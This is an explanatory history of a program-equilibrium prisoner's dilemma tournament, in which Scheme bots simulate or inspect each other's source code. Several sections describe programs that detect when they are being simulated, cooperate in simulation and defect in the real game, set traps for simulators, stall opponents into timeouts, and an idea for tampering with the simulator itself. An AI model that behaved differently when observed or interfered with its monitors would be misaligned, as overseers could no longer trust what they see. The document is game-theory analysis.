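| 8 | 7 | C | C | 2, 2 |
| 10 | 9 | C | D | 3, 0 |
| 12 | 11 | D | D | 1, 1 |

Both programs cooperate if the guess is too high and defect if it is too low. The exploiter gets its 3 points only if the guess is exactly right.

So8res at first advised keeping the rank secret, so that an opponent couldn't read the counter in the code and adapt to it. BloodyShrimp, who submitted entry N, pointed out that a plainly visible counter was safe. An exploiter receives the number 10 both when it really plays a rank 10 MimicBot and when a rank 11 MimicBot simulates it, and it has to respond the same way each time. A program that cooperated with even ranks and defected against odd ones would get 0 points from the even ranks and 3 from the odd ones, for an average of 1.5. Cooperating with every rank would get it 2. So8res agreed and corrected the advice.

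Defecting against MimicBots of rank k is worthwhile only if the field has more than twice as many of them as MimicBots of rank k + 1. Defecting earns 1 point from each MimicBot of rank k, while cooperating with rank k code earns 2 points from each MimicBot of rank k + 1, because those programs copy that move. If there were one MimicBot at each rank from 1 to 100, an exploiter's best option would be to defect against rank 100 alone, which would gain it one point over all hundred games.

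### The plan for a group of MimicBots

So8res wanted many entrants to submit ranked MimicBots with different ranks. The bots would all cooperate with one another, and no exploiter could profit from more than a few of them. People are bad at picking random numbers and might choose the same few, so So8res suggested having the program generate the rank with the expression `(+ 3 (random 1000))`, which makes every rank from 3 to 1002 equally likely.

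The minimum rank of 3 was a concession to entrants who had already submitted programs. A rank 1 MimicBot punishes any opponent that defects against CooperateBots, and a rank 2 MimicBot punishes any opponent that defects against JusticeBots. So8res expected many earlier entries to do one or both. A rank 3 MimicBot could still cooperate with those entries because it checks only how the opponent treats a rank 2 MimicBot.

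All ranks above that minimum were equivalent in theory, but So8res favoured high ones because some programs might need to see a deep chain before they recognised a MimicBot, and others might mistake a quick answer for weakness. High ranks take more time to run, though. Two programs of rank 1000 would need about 2,000 nested simulations, which leaves 5 milliseconds for each within the 10-second limit.

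Choosing the rank at random created a weakness, because the submitted program contained the expression that drew the number, while its copies contained only a plain number. An opponent could detect that the text had changed between the simulation and the real game, and BloodyShrimp's entry exploited this.

BloodyShrimp found the appeal irritating because it gave away several of the main insights into the problem and would make the field more uniform and less interesting, though it also made BloodyShrimp's own MimicBot a little safer. BloodyShrimp begged anyone with further ideas to keep them quiet until the contest was over, and suspected that So8res was planning to exploit the group that the appeal would create.

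So8res answered that Mennen's rules encouraged people to discuss ways of cooperating, and that the contest had no best program, since whoever best guessed what others would submit would win. For example, a program that defects against CooperateBots gains points but loses the chance to exploit JusticeBots. So8res thought it worth giving up those points if JusticeBots outnumbered CooperateBots. The actual threshold is lower. Cooperating with a CooperateBot gives up 1 point and a JusticeBot's cooperation adds 2, so one JusticeBot for every two CooperateBots is enough to break even.

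BloodyShrimp accepted that guessing what others would submit was part of the game, but would have preferred the entries to come from people's separate ideas. So8res had written in the appeal, "I doubt that anyone is mad enough to submit a CooperateBot," but three people submitted one.

The ranked design also drew a technical objection from nshepperd, who wrote entry P. In the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, nshepperd called such programs "stupid pseudo-mimics" because they test the opponent against a different program from the one it is playing, and because some proof-based programs would defect against every rank.

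### JusticeBot and the dispute over entry B

A user called wubbles submitted the contest's best-known JusticeBot and announced in the thread that it cooperated only with opponents that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Wubbles conceded that somebody could write a program to exploit it, but said this would be "a bit tricky" because the source was secret before the contest.

Secrecy gave a JusticeBot little protection, because an exploiter could beat it without recognising it, by cooperating with CooperateBots and defecting against everything else, as Quinn's entry did. Disguising the CooperateBot used in the test could make this harder, but the announcement told everybody what to look for. The announcement could even have lost JusticeBots points, because a JusticeBot defects against a plain DefectBot and gets 1 point, but gets 0 against a program that has learned to pass its test and then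 defect. So8res gave the likely attacks on JusticeBots as a reason not to submit a rank 1 MimicBot.

Yudkowsky joked that one should defect against CooperateBot to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot. Another reader thought the program wubbles had described was safe from exploitation, because they had confused it with JustBot, a program in the theoretical literature. JustBot checks whether the opponent cooperates with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot is much harder to exploit than a CooperateBot. After Yudkowsky's reply, the reader agreed that wubbles's program was easy to exploit.

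The announcement may not have been true. According to another reply in the same thread, wubbles submitted the reverse, a program that defected only against opponents that would cooperate with CooperateBot. If so, the announcement was a bluff, and the program would have defected against anyone who believed it and cooperated with CooperateBots in the hope of winning an easy 3 points.

Mennen's list of entrants does not include the name wubbles, but Watson Ladd's entry B appears to be the program in question. Two comments made after Mennen published the code suggest that B was a true JusticeBot. Quinn hoped to trick B by cooperating with CooperateBots, which makes sense only if B rewarded that behaviour. Sniffnoy, who had gone through the code of all the entries, expected B to defect against Sniffnoy's own unfinished program, which would have defected against CooperateBots. A program with the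 reverse rule would have cooperated with Sniffnoy's.

B was therefore probably the program promised in the announcement, and the reply about a bluff may have been a joke or a guess. But if wubbles and Ladd were different people, the reply could be about another program.

In the reruns, B averaged about a point less than the field. BloodyShrimp said after the contest that more entries had used simple tests like this than expected, and that most of entry N's successful exploits came from them.

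### Timers, threads and eval

Since a slow opponent could make a MimicBot time out, So8res told entrants to run each simulation in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. The main thread waits for the simulation's result, and if none arrives in time, it stops the simulation and defects.

Racket had a command to time a function but, as Sniffnoy noted, no command to stop one at a deadline, so entrants had to write their own. According to Sniffnoy's notes under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the four longest programs (selbram's K, BloodyShrimp's N, nshepperd's P and So8res's R) all used threads.

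These home-made timers were not exact. A participant who posted one in the announcement thread was told that Racket's "sleep" command guarantees only a minimum wait. The timer may therefore go off late on a busy computer, and nested simulations keep the computer busy. The participant considered checking the clock after each simulation and discarding late answers, but if that check came after 11 seconds, the program would already have exceeded its time limit and failed. Measuring the processor time used by each simulation seemed better, though the participant was not sure that it would work with nested threads.

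The eval command also caused trouble. One entrant who tried it in a program file found that Racket did not recognise the plus sign, because eval was working without the usual library of commands. Mennen promised that eval would work normally in the contest, and said that this might mean pasting the programs into Racket's interactive window. nshepperd's P, which had its own substitute for eval, still crashed whenever it simulated a program that used eval, as every MimicBot does.

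### How the copying programs scored

| Letter | Entry | Official score | Rerun mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | So8res, NateBot | 33 | 32.93 |
| F | Billy, Mimic-- | 27 | 29.62 |
| B | Watson Ladd | 27 | 28.53 |
| T | HonoreDB | 23 | 26.43 |

So8res's NateBot did best of the four. Its official score almost exactly matched its average in the reruns, which was the fifth highest and about 3.5 points above the field's average. NateBot was more elaborate than the program in the public instructions. One reader thought most of its extra code dealt with special cases that never came up, and Zvi called So8res's published analysis "COMPLETELY wrong" because So8res had prepared for sophisticated opponents and neglected the simple ones. Even so, NateBot beat most of the simple programs on average, including both coin-flippers, which it beat by a point or less.

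Billy did not explain Mimic-- in the discussion. In several programming languages, two minus signs after a variable's name lower its value by one, so the name suggests a MimicBot with a counter, like the ones So8res had described. Mimic-- did slightly worse in the official run than it did on average in the reruns, where its average score was almost the same as the field's.

HonoreDB's T was a cut-down version of a more ambitious program. The original had bugs when moved to Mennen's version of Scheme, and HonoreDB "hastily lobotomized it" before the deadline. T kept only the double run against a disguised DefectBot, followed by a plain MimicBot. HonoreDB had no time to add some of the obvious safeguards.

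Defecting against the three CooperateBots should have earned T 9 points. That leaves 14 points of its official score from the other 17 games, and about 17.4 points of its average score in the reruns. Mutual defection in all 17 games would have earned it 17.

Quinn's nine-second delay caused one of T's failures. T had to run its opponent at least twice, so it timed out and scored 0 instead of 1. T also cooperated with selbram's K in the official run, although K defected against everyone. HonoreDB was not sure whether K was designed to fool T or was just lucky.

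Even a MimicBot without bugs would have needed at least five opponents that returned its cooperation to outscore a DefectBot, which always defects. Compared with a DefectBot, a perfect MimicBot gains 1 point against each opponent that cooperates only when it expects cooperation in return. But it loses 1 point by cooperating with each CooperateBot, and against a random program it loses, on average, as much as that program's chance of cooperating. Against the three CooperateBots, the two coin-flippers and Sy's program, it would have lost 3 + 1 + 0.2 = 4.2 points. K's author, selbram, had "expected a lot more MimicBot variants and mutual cooperations".

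## Programs built to exploit the simulators

A program that simulates its opponent usually shows it a different text from the one it will receive in the real game. An opponent that reacts to the difference can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game for points. Three entries did this, and they had the first, second and fourth highest averages in the reruns. Quinn (S) and BloodyShrimp (N) planned it, but selbram (K) had wanted to cooperate with other MimicBots and submitted a program that defected against everybody.

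A program scores 20 points if all its games end in mutual defection. Compared with that baseline, each game of mutual cooperation adds 1 point, and each successful exploit, in which the program defects and its opponent cooperates, adds 2. Cooperating with a defector subtracts 1.

| Letter | Entry | Official score | Rerun mean | Mutual cooperations in the official run | Exploits in the official run |
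|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | 3 | 5 |
| K | selbram | 34 | 36.15 | 0 | 7 |
| N | BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.37 | at least 3 | at most 6 |

The last two columns follow from the official scores and from what participants reported about each program's moves. They count both planned exploits and lucky exploits of random programs.

### Quinn's S

S cooperated with CooperateBots. Against anything else, it slept for nine seconds and then defected.

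S cooperated with CooperateBots to exploit JusticeBots, which cooperate with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Watson Ladd's B was a JusticeBot, and it cooperated with S while S defected. S gave up 1 point against each of the three real CooperateBots in the tournament, so it needed at least two opponents that relied on this test to come out ahead.

S made five exploits in the official run and an average of about seven in the reruns. Bad luck against the random programs could explain most of that difference. On average, the two coin-flippers and Sy's program should together have cooperated with S 1.2 times per run, and itaibn's G probably cooperated at least another 0.5 times. Sy's program defected against S in the official run. If the other three did too, S missed nearly two exploits it would normally have made, worth almost 4 points.

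The sleep had a separate purpose, which was to make opponents that simulated S more than once run out of time. S itself had to answer within 10 seconds, so Quinn could not safely make it wait much longer than nine. An opponent that ran S once on something other than a CooperateBot still had about a second left to return a move. An opponent that did so twice needed 18 seconds and timed out unless its author had written a timer.

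In the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Quinn explained that anybody who ran S twice like this would see that it defects and would defect in return. S would then get 1 point whether or not the opponent finished, so Quinn "might as well lower their score by 1".

Making an opponent time out helps S only if the opponent was going to defect. In that case, the opponent loses 1 point and S loses nothing. If the opponent was going to cooperate, S scores 1 instead of 3, and the opponent scores 0 either way. After the results, Quinn began to doubt the assumption that these opponents would have defected. HonoreDB's T, which had timed out against S, had cooperated with K even though K defected against everyone. The assumption was probably right for T's game against S, though. Without the sleep, T would have run S twice on a disguised DefectBot and seen S defect both times. T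 would then have run S on a copy of T, seen S defect again, and defected too.

### Points and rank

Quinn gained no points from the delay, as Mennen had intended. But the prize went to the highest total, so lowering a rival's score could help as much as raising one's own.

Caspar Oesterheld discusses this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, using Mennen's contest as one of the examples. Suppose that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can occasionally remove 100 points from an opponent's score, secretly and without losing any of their own. A player who cares only about points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about rank always should, even if it meant losing a few points. Oesterheld considers paying entrants in proportion to their points the most principled solution, but impractical, partly because it would reward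 people just for entering.

Spite is less useful in a larger field. Between two players, lowering the opponent's score is as good as winning points, but in a large field a randomly chosen victim is unlikely to be a close rival. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive is fairly weak in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because they offer no way to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. Mennen's rules did offer one, since a program lost nothing by stalling against an opponent that was certain to defect. But stalling took away at most 1 point per opponent, and Quinn's delay did not affect the random programs that took the top three places, because they never simulated anybody. K lost no points to it either, since K still defected in all 20 games. T, the only victim Quinn named, finished with 23 points instead of 24.

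S's high average in the reruns came from the opponents that cooperated with it, not from the sleep, because a delay never raises a program's own score.

The user solipsist suggested that any second tournament ban timing and threads, and give both players −1 if either failed to finish. Under that scoring rule, S and T would each have lost 2 points because of Quinn's delay, so S would not have gained on T and would have fallen relative to everyone else. The drawback is that an entrant would also lose 2 points whenever an opponent got stuck because of its author's mistake.

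Oesterheld's remedy keeps the payoffs the same. The organiser divides the entries into two groups, has each program play only the members of the other group, and ranks it only against its own group. Lowering an opponent's score then no longer improves a program's rank. However, each program meets only about half as many opponents. Mennen's 21 entries would have played 10 or 11 games each instead of 20, in a contest where luck already had a large effect on the results.

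### Stalling as a whole strategy

After the results came out, fractalman, who had not entered, described a program called Hawkbot that would spend 9.999 seconds "dithering" and then defect. fractalman thought Hawkbot would do "insanely well" against any program that tried to run it. When fractalman learned that Mennen had allowed threads, fractalman proposed replacing the dithering with a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until the computer can hardly do anything else.

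BloodyShrimp called Hawkbot "awful", because the most a player can get from an opponent that fails to answer is 1 point. wedrifid added that any sensible simulator would have a timer, so Hawkbot would get its 1 point from an ordinary defection. fractalman thought a timeout gave both players 0, but admitted misreading the payoffs after Quinn pointed out that the defector still got 1.

Hawkbot stalls and defects like S, but it also defects against CooperateBot, even a simulated one. It therefore fails a JusticeBot's test and gets 1 point from that match, where S gets 3. Against each real CooperateBot, it gets 1 point more than S.

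A program could also stall to help another. A commenter imagined a "Collaborateurbot" that timed out against everyone except its secret partner. But under Mennen's payoffs, a timeout lowered an opponent's score no more than a defection did, unless the opponent ran the program without a timer and so timed out too. The helper could have done nearly as well by defecting against everyone but its partner. Another commenter suspected that schemes like this were the reason for the rule against multiple entries.

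### selbram's K

K was a MimicBot that also checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own code. selbram added this check mainly so that K would defect against CooperateBots, random programs and anything else that did not meaningfully simulate its opponent.

A program can make such a check by running its opponent on a probe, a small program that compares the code it receives with the opponent's code. A MimicBot that simulates the probe passes it a copy of its own code, so the two match. A CooperateBot or a coin-flipper never runs the probe, and a JusticeBot passes it the code of a CooperateBot instead.

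At least seven of K's opponents were CooperateBots, random programs or JusticeBots, so K had few MimicBots to cooperate with. Even a MimicBot could fail the check if it followed So8res's design, because the copy it passes on has a lower counter and does not match the original. HonoreDB pointed out more generally that the first copy a self-reproducing program makes often differs from the text its author submitted, although it works the same way. Only later copies are identical to one another.

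This would explain how K got T to cooperate:

1. T ran K twice on a disguised DefectBot. The DefectBot failed K's check, so K defected and T moved on to its second test.
2. T ran K on a copy of T. That copy could reproduce itself exactly, so it passed the check, and K went on to act as a MimicBot and cooperated. T copied the move.
3. In the real game, K received the text that HonoreDB had submitted. The first copy made from it was different, so K defected.

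HonoreDB suggested this explanation but thought K might just have been lucky. selbram confirmed that K had the check. BloodyShrimp had also suspected that K sometimes cooperated in simulations.

The reruns are evidence against luck. If K always defected, its average score of 36.15 means that about 8.1 opponents cooperated with it per run. A commenter examined the seven programs that cooperated with K in the official run and found that all except T and Sy's program would always cooperate with a plain DefectBot. Those five, the two coin-flippers and Sy's program should together account for about 6.2 cooperations per run. itaibn's G could add at most one more, which leaves nearly one for T and the remaining programs. T therefore probably cooperated with K in most of the reruns.

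The same commenter considered K a reasonable stand-in for DefectBot, which nobody had entered. With K's luck against Sy's program, a DefectBot would have gotten at least six programs to cooperate and scored at least 32 points. Defecting scored well in this field, and K's extra code added at most 2 points, all from playing T.

### BloodyShrimp's N

N was a MimicBot with a low rank that also tracked the length of its opponent's code. BloodyShrimp thought of the idea in the first days of the contest but feared that it would make N cooperate with too many defectors. The idea looked more promising after So8res appealed for ranked MimicBots, because the code of a MimicBot with a random rank would change length only once, when a plain number replaced the expression that generated the rank.

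N could make use of this because it wrote the opponent's length into the copy of itself that it used in simulations. From BloodyShrimp's description, a game against a MimicBot with a random rank would go like this:

1. To choose its own move, N records the length of the MimicBot's submitted code and runs the MimicBot on a copy of N that carries the record.
2. The MimicBot runs that copy of N on a copy of itself. The copy of N finds that the length has changed and returns D. The MimicBot returns D as well, and N plays D.
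3. To choose its move, the MimicBot runs N on one of its own copies. The length no longer changes, so N behaves like an ordinary MimicBot and cooperates. The MimicBot plays C.

N gets 3 points, one more than it could have had by cooperating, and the MimicBot, whose length changes only once, gets 0. If the opponent's length changed with every copy, N would defect in the third step too, and each program would get 1 point instead of the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

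Hardly any MimicBots with random ranks appeared, and N made most of its planned exploits against programs with simple tests, where the same mechanism works. When N runs a JusticeBot, the JusticeBot runs N's copy on a CooperateBot. The CooperateBot is much shorter than the JusticeBot, so N's copy returns D, the JusticeBot also returns D, and N defects. When the JusticeBot chooses its own move, it runs the original N on a CooperateBot. The original N has no earlier length to compare. The CooperateBot cooperates, so N returns C and the JusticeBot cooperates.

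N also cooperated with the three real CooperateBots. BloodyShrimp said there were several reasons not to exploit them. A program that defected against CooperateBots would have failed the JusticeBots' test.

The fear about defectors proved unfounded. N cooperated with a defector only once, because of a random move. It scored 34 points in total. Starting from 20 and subtracting 1 for that game leaves 19, so its mutual cooperations plus twice its exploits must add up to the remaining 15. It had at least three mutual cooperations, so it made at most six exploits.

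BloodyShrimp attributed most of N's predictable mutual defections to opponents that reacted to particular features of N's source code or had confused tests. caa's O had a confused test. If an opponent cooperated with a CooperateBot, O played whatever move that opponent would make against a DefectBot. N cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against DefectBots, so O defected against N. Some of the other mutual defections came from N's own length check.

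### Looking for signs of a simulation

S, K and N all responded to the text they received. Other participants wanted a program to detect directly whether it was being simulated. One of them noted before the contest that this would make the rest easy, because the program could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

One proposal was for a program to check the time and cooperate if most of the 10 seconds had gone, since this would indicate that it was deep inside a chain of simulations. Another was to measure how many unfinished function calls lay above the program, for instance by making further calls until the computer reported an error. But a simulator could hide both clues if it included a complete interpreter for the opponent's code, with a false clock and a false call count. Somebody replied that if both players did this, each interpreter would run the other until time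 ran out.

Quinn's S contained a small trap for simulators that altered its code. Quinn had heard at a meetup that some players might delete the sleep command from an opponent's program before running it, so S included a condition involving the clock that could never be true in normal play. Quinn meant it to mislead any simulator that had removed the delay, but no entry had done so. HonoreDB's T also contained a sleep command, but Sniffnoy, who read through the entries, could not work out its purpose.

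A reader called hylleddin had considered looping forever whenever the opponent's code was very short, reasoning that a short program was probably a test case inside somebody else's simulation. That guess would often have been wrong in this tournament, because the three CooperateBots were real opponents. Looping instead of defecting would have scored one point less against each of them.

The most drastic idea was to interfere with the simulator itself. Before the contest, a participant imagined a "PoltergeistBot" that would always defect and force any program that ran it to cooperate. nshepperd realised afterwards that something like this might have been possible, because simulated code in Racket's interactive window could change definitions that the simulator also used, perhaps even the meaning of "if". Another participant had looked for such a method but gave up because it required too much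 knowledge of Mennen's setup. That participant had also tried, unsuccessfully, to pass information between simulations through the random number generator's seed. Sniffnoy found no entry that redefined Scheme's basic commands.

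## Programs that searched the opponent's text, and the plans for cliques

A program could also examine its opponent's code without running it. This takes almost no time, cannot cause an infinite regress and gives the opponent no chance to behave differently when simulated. Entrants hoped to use it to recognise allies and predict what unfamiliar programs would do.

### CliqueBot

The oldest way to recognise an ally is to check whether it is a copy. A CliqueBot cooperates with programs whose source code matches its own and defects against everything else. In Scheme, with `my-source` standing for the text that the program produces with a quine, it looks like this:

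```
(lambda (opponent)
    (if (equal? opponent my-source)
        'C
        'D))
```

Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the new program gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues also call CliqueBot "unexploitable" in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, because no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. McAfee wrote his early version as a formula in the theory of computable functions, and Howard wrote his in BASIC. Tennenholtz later arrived at the same program in his research on multi-agent systems.

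This method is weak because the match has to be exact. Scheme discards spaces and comments when it turns a program into a list, so those could differ, but one changed letter in a variable's name would make two CliqueBots defect against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but the list changes the program's own text, so an ordinary CliqueBot on the list would no longer cooperate in return. Two programs can still cooperate this way only if their programmers anticipated each other.

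A CliqueBot with no copies in the tournament plays exactly like a DefectBot. A CliqueBot gains an extra point for each copy it meets, because the two cooperate instead of both defecting.

### Attempts to build a clique

Participants in the announcement thread knew the idea as AbsolutismBot, and one suspected that the winners would be people who had agreed in advance to submit nearly the same CliqueBot. ThrustVectoring wanted to let members submit different programs. Each program would start with the same 117 characters, which told it to cooperate with any program that started the same way. Members could then add any strategy they liked for playing against other programs. ThrustVectoring conceded that this would not help anyone beat the other members and would only make everyone outside the group lose.

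Another participant objected that an author could keep the required opening and override it with later code. This is easy in Scheme, where a function with several expressions returns the value of the last one. If the shared opening ended just after the instruction to cooperate, a cheat could close that expression and add a final `'D`, producing a program that looked like a member but always defected.

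Somebody else posted a Scheme template that avoided this problem. It compared the structure of the two programs instead of their opening characters:

1. Each member stored a template of the shared code, with the number 0 where the author's own strategy went and 2 where the template itself went.
2. It went through the template and the opponent's code together, piece by piece.
3. At a 0 it accepted anything. At a 2 it required an exact copy of the template. Everywhere else the two had to be the same.
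4. If everything matched, it cooperated. Otherwise it ran the author's own strategy.

A program with an extra expression at the end would not have matched the template, so the cheat with the final `'D` would have failed. The author's own strategy ran only against outsiders and could not affect how members treated each other. Any program that matched the template therefore had to cooperate with the others that matched it.

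The template still had some of CliqueBot's rigidity. A reader pointed out that one line, which recorded the starting time, was unnecessary. The author tested it and found that it made no significant difference, but kept it because the code was already public. If the line had been removed, programs built on the old and new versions would not have matched and would have treated each other as outsiders.

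Mennen's ban on copying another entrant's code blocked the plan. Entrants could describe their programs to each other, but two people working from the same description will almost never write the same code. One participant had suggested comparing what programs do instead of how they are written, for example by ignoring variable names. No method can do this reliably for all programs, and independently written programs would differ in much more than variable names.

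A clique based on a shared number would have needed hardly any common code. One participant suggested cooperating with any program that contained 1415926535, the first ten decimals of pi. The number would have shown that a program's author knew about the agreement, but not that the program would keep it. Anyone who had read the thread could have included the number, defected, and scored 3 points against every program that followed the agreement. Keeping the number secret would have excluded strangers but would not have stopped a member from cheating.

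Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, recalled that many entrants in a later contest on Manifold, a prediction-market site, used a password, cooperating with programs that contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". Filan thought that this did not quite make sense on reflection, but that simple text checks could be better than nothing for a program that could not do much computation on its opponent's code.

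Clique programs also risked losing the cooperation of outsiders. During the argument about quines, one participant had proposed testing an opponent by running two disguised copies of it against each other. A CliqueBot's copies would fail to recognise each other and defect, as would copies of a program that relied on the template or on a visible password. The proposer admitted that a program could pass by using a signal that survived the disguise.

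### Who would win if a clique did

One participant worried that a large clique would share first place, and wondered whether the rules should discourage it. Yudkowsky asked why that wouldn't be a fair result. The participant agreed that it was fair, but wanted a contest more like a fight over a single escape pod. VincentYu had already promised to split the half-bitcoin prize evenly in a tie.

Clique members would not necessarily tie, because they could treat outsiders differently, and the one that did best against the rest of the field would win. Another reply pointed out that if a clique cared only about first place, the other members would give up points to help a designated winner. In a clique of five, each member plays four games against the others. If they all cooperate, each gets 8 points from those games. If four of them let the fifth exploit them but still cooperate with each other,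 the fifth gets 12 points instead of 8 and the others get 6 each, which lowers the group's total by 4.

The actual scores give a rough idea of how large a clique would have had to be to beat Sy's 39. A DefectBot would have scored at least 32 in the official run, getting 1 point from each opponent that defected against it. Suppose clique members who defected against all outsiders had replaced some of those opponents. The clique would have needed nine members if they shared their points, or five if they sacrificed themselves for a leader.

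Teams had already entered tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra* describes Slany and Kienreich's entries in competitions in 2004 and 2005, including a set of strategies that worked together. Mennen allowed a team to submit one program but saw no point in adding up the scores of several programs. The rules did not clearly prevent a few friends from submitting separate programs that shared a secret number.

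There is no sign that anyone carried out a plan for a clique. Several participants read the published code, and none reported finding a password shared between entries or a program that gave way to a chosen partner. So8res's appeal for ranked MimicBots was the most serious attempt to organise a group, and those programs did not need matching code to cooperate.

The only known sign of a clique was in BloodyShrimp's N, which tried to recognise itself. After the contest, someone suggested that entries should also play against their own copies, and BloodyShrimp told anyone entering a future tournament against the same programs to put "LightninRoy" in their code. N had evidently been looking for that word. N was the only member of its clique and Mennen did not match programs against themselves, so the check gained it nothing. Once BloodyShrimp had published the word, a defector could presumably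 have used it too.

### Searching for a visible promise

Some entrants wanted their programs to base their moves on the code of unfamiliar opponents. Before the deadline, So8res announced a bot that would check whether the opponent returned its answer from a conditional statement whose first possible result was C. If so, the bot might cooperate, depending on the condition. Otherwise it would defect.

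Someone asked why C had to come first. So8res agreed this was arbitrary, but thought many programs would be "twitchy" and that anyone hoping for mutual cooperation should make their willingness obvious. As a condition, So8res suggested testing whether the opponent cooperated with a slightly altered copy of the program.

solipsist replied with a trick:

```
(lambda (x)
    (let ([eq? (lambda (left right) #f)])
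      (if (eq? 1 1)
          'C
          ...)))
```

The second line redefines `eq?`, which normally checks whether two things are the same, so that it always returns false. The program therefore goes on to whatever comes after the C, though it would seem certain to cooperate if `eq?` had its usual meaning.

So8res said that the trick would not have worked. The first version of the bot began by rewriting the opponent's code in a standard form, which turned every kind of conditional into a plain "if" and showed which names the program had redefined. But the bot still had to work out whether the condition would be true, and So8res found that hardly easier than working out whether the whole program would return C or D. So8res concluded that solipsist's MimicBot was the better idea.

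Somebody in the thread proposed TabooBot, which had a simpler rule. It would defect if the letter D appeared anywhere in its opponent's code and cooperate otherwise. To cooperate with its own copies, it would have to produce its D indirectly, and a dishonest opponent could do the same. solipsist thought that a program without a D in its code would have to copy one from its opponent's code, and that the opponent could plant decoys against this. In fact Scheme can build a symbol from a character's number, which is 68 for D, so the program would not have needed its opponent's code. TabooBot would also have defected against most honest programs, since a JusticeBot or a ranked MimicBot normally contains a D to use against defectors.

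### Entry U and other word searches

SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot (U) came last with 20 points and was also last in the reruns. In the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, hylleddin explained that U cooperated with selbram's K because K's code contained the word "quine". U would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, hylleddin wrote, because a DefectBot's code contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". U apparently defected when it found "eval" or "thread" without "quine".

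So8res's public instructions used "quine" as the name of a function, so the search may have been meant to find MimicBots. But authors can name their functions anything, and K contained the word and defected against everyone. U probably lost more points by cooperating with programs that had none of the three words. The coin-flippers and Sy's program ignored their opponents and didn't need those words, so U presumably cooperated with them. Sy's program defected against U. U scored at least 12 points less than a DefectBot would have.

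At least one entry besides U would have cooperated with a DefectBot. Before submitting, the entrant noticed that the program did this and also defected against itself. They took this as a bad sign but "didn't bother changing it", and were later relieved not to have finished last.

BloodyShrimp found that N reacted to features of its opponents' code. Other entries did too, but BloodyShrimp did not name them. The most likely candidates are skepsci's D, Devin Bayer's E, Alexei's L and LEmma's M, because nobody in the discussion explained how these programs chose their moves.

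### Estimating influence

nshepperd's P tried to find out whether the opponent would cooperate if P did. nshepperd described the idea with solipsist's MimicBot as the example. In the MimicBot's code, replace the step that runs the opponent with a plain C, and then with a plain D. The MimicBot is far more likely to cooperate in the first case, so it is worth cooperating with. A CooperateBot's move would be the same in both cases.

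An earlier version of P also required its opponent to defect against DefectBot, which would have let P exploit CooperateBots. The condition would also have made JusticeBots defect against P, so nshepperd removed it, but regretted this after seeing that three CooperateBots had entered. Because of P's trouble with eval, the tournament did not fairly test the main idea.

Sniffnoy's unfinished program would have measured its influence on the opponent by rewriting the opponent's code to return a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities instead of a move. For example, the core of solipsist's MimicBot returns C one time in a hundred and otherwise runs the opponent. The rewritten MimicBot would have followed both branches and reported a 1% chance of a fixed C and a 99% chance of a move that depended on Sniffnoy's program. Since 99% is more than half, Sniffnoy's program would have cooperated.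 It would have defected against CooperateBots, DefectBots and random programs, whose moves it could not affect.

This method worked as long as each branch only returned a value. However, Scheme's `set!` command changes the value of an existing variable. If each branch used `set!` to store its result in the same variable, following both would overwrite the first result with the second, and the calculation would lose the 1% chance. Three entries (K, L and R) used commands of this kind. BloodyShrimp had experimented with a cruder analysis that avoided the problem. It only marked each variable that might contain something produced by `eval`, and then any variable that depended on a marked one.

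Sniffnoy planned to defect against programs that used features the analysis could not handle, and warned entrants not to redefine Scheme's syntax. But Sniffnoy's own program seemed to need some of the forbidden features. BloodyShrimp thought that in a field with enough MimicBots, Sniffnoy's policy would lead to too many mutual defections to win.

Even a perfect analysis would have led Sniffnoy's program to the wrong move against Watson Ladd's JusticeBot, B. B's move depended on its opponent's move against a CooperateBot. The analysis would therefore have shown that Sniffnoy's program could influence B, and the program would have cooperated. But it would have defected against the CooperateBot in B's test, so B would have defected against it. The analysis checked only whether B's move depended on Sniffnoy's program, when it should have checked whether cooperating with B would make B cooperate.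 After the contest, Sniffnoy planned to measure how much the program could change the probabilities of the opponent's moves.

### The dispute over Rice's theorem

After the results came out, Richard Kennaway argued that these difficulties were unavoidable. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Kennaway concluded that no analysis of an opponent's source code was guaranteed to reveal anything interesting unless the code's author had made it easy to analyse.

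No program can always tell whether an opponent will cooperate with it. If one could, it could also tell whether any given computation finishes, because an opponent can be written to carry out that computation and then return C. This opponent cooperates only if the computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether a computation will finish.

Kennaway suggested two changes to the rules. One was to hide the source code and only let programs run each other, though Kennaway suspected this would turn the contest back into an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The other was to let each program come with claims about its own behaviour and proofs that the organiser's computer could check. For example, a program could prove that it always cooperated. Kennaway thought a promise to cooperate with "anyone who cooperates with me" would be inadmissible, because nobody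 could check in general who met the condition. A promise to cooperate with anyone who proved the same promise might work, but only if everybody used exactly the same sentence, so entrants would have had to agree on the wording beforehand, much as members of a clique would.

skepsci, who wrote entry D, replied that a program could simply cooperate with any opponent that supplied a proof that it would cooperate. Kennaway objected to the word "me", because a program cannot recognise every other program that behaves as it does. skepsci answered that it didn't need to. Its source code identifies it, and an opponent can prove something about that particular code.

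skepsci also gave an example of what the theorem allows. A program can cooperate with every program that always cooperates and defect against every program that always defects. The JusticeBot in Mennen's announcement already does this, by running its opponent once and copying the result. What the theorem rules out is a program that cooperates with all unconditional cooperators and defects against everything else, because it would have to classify every other program correctly too.

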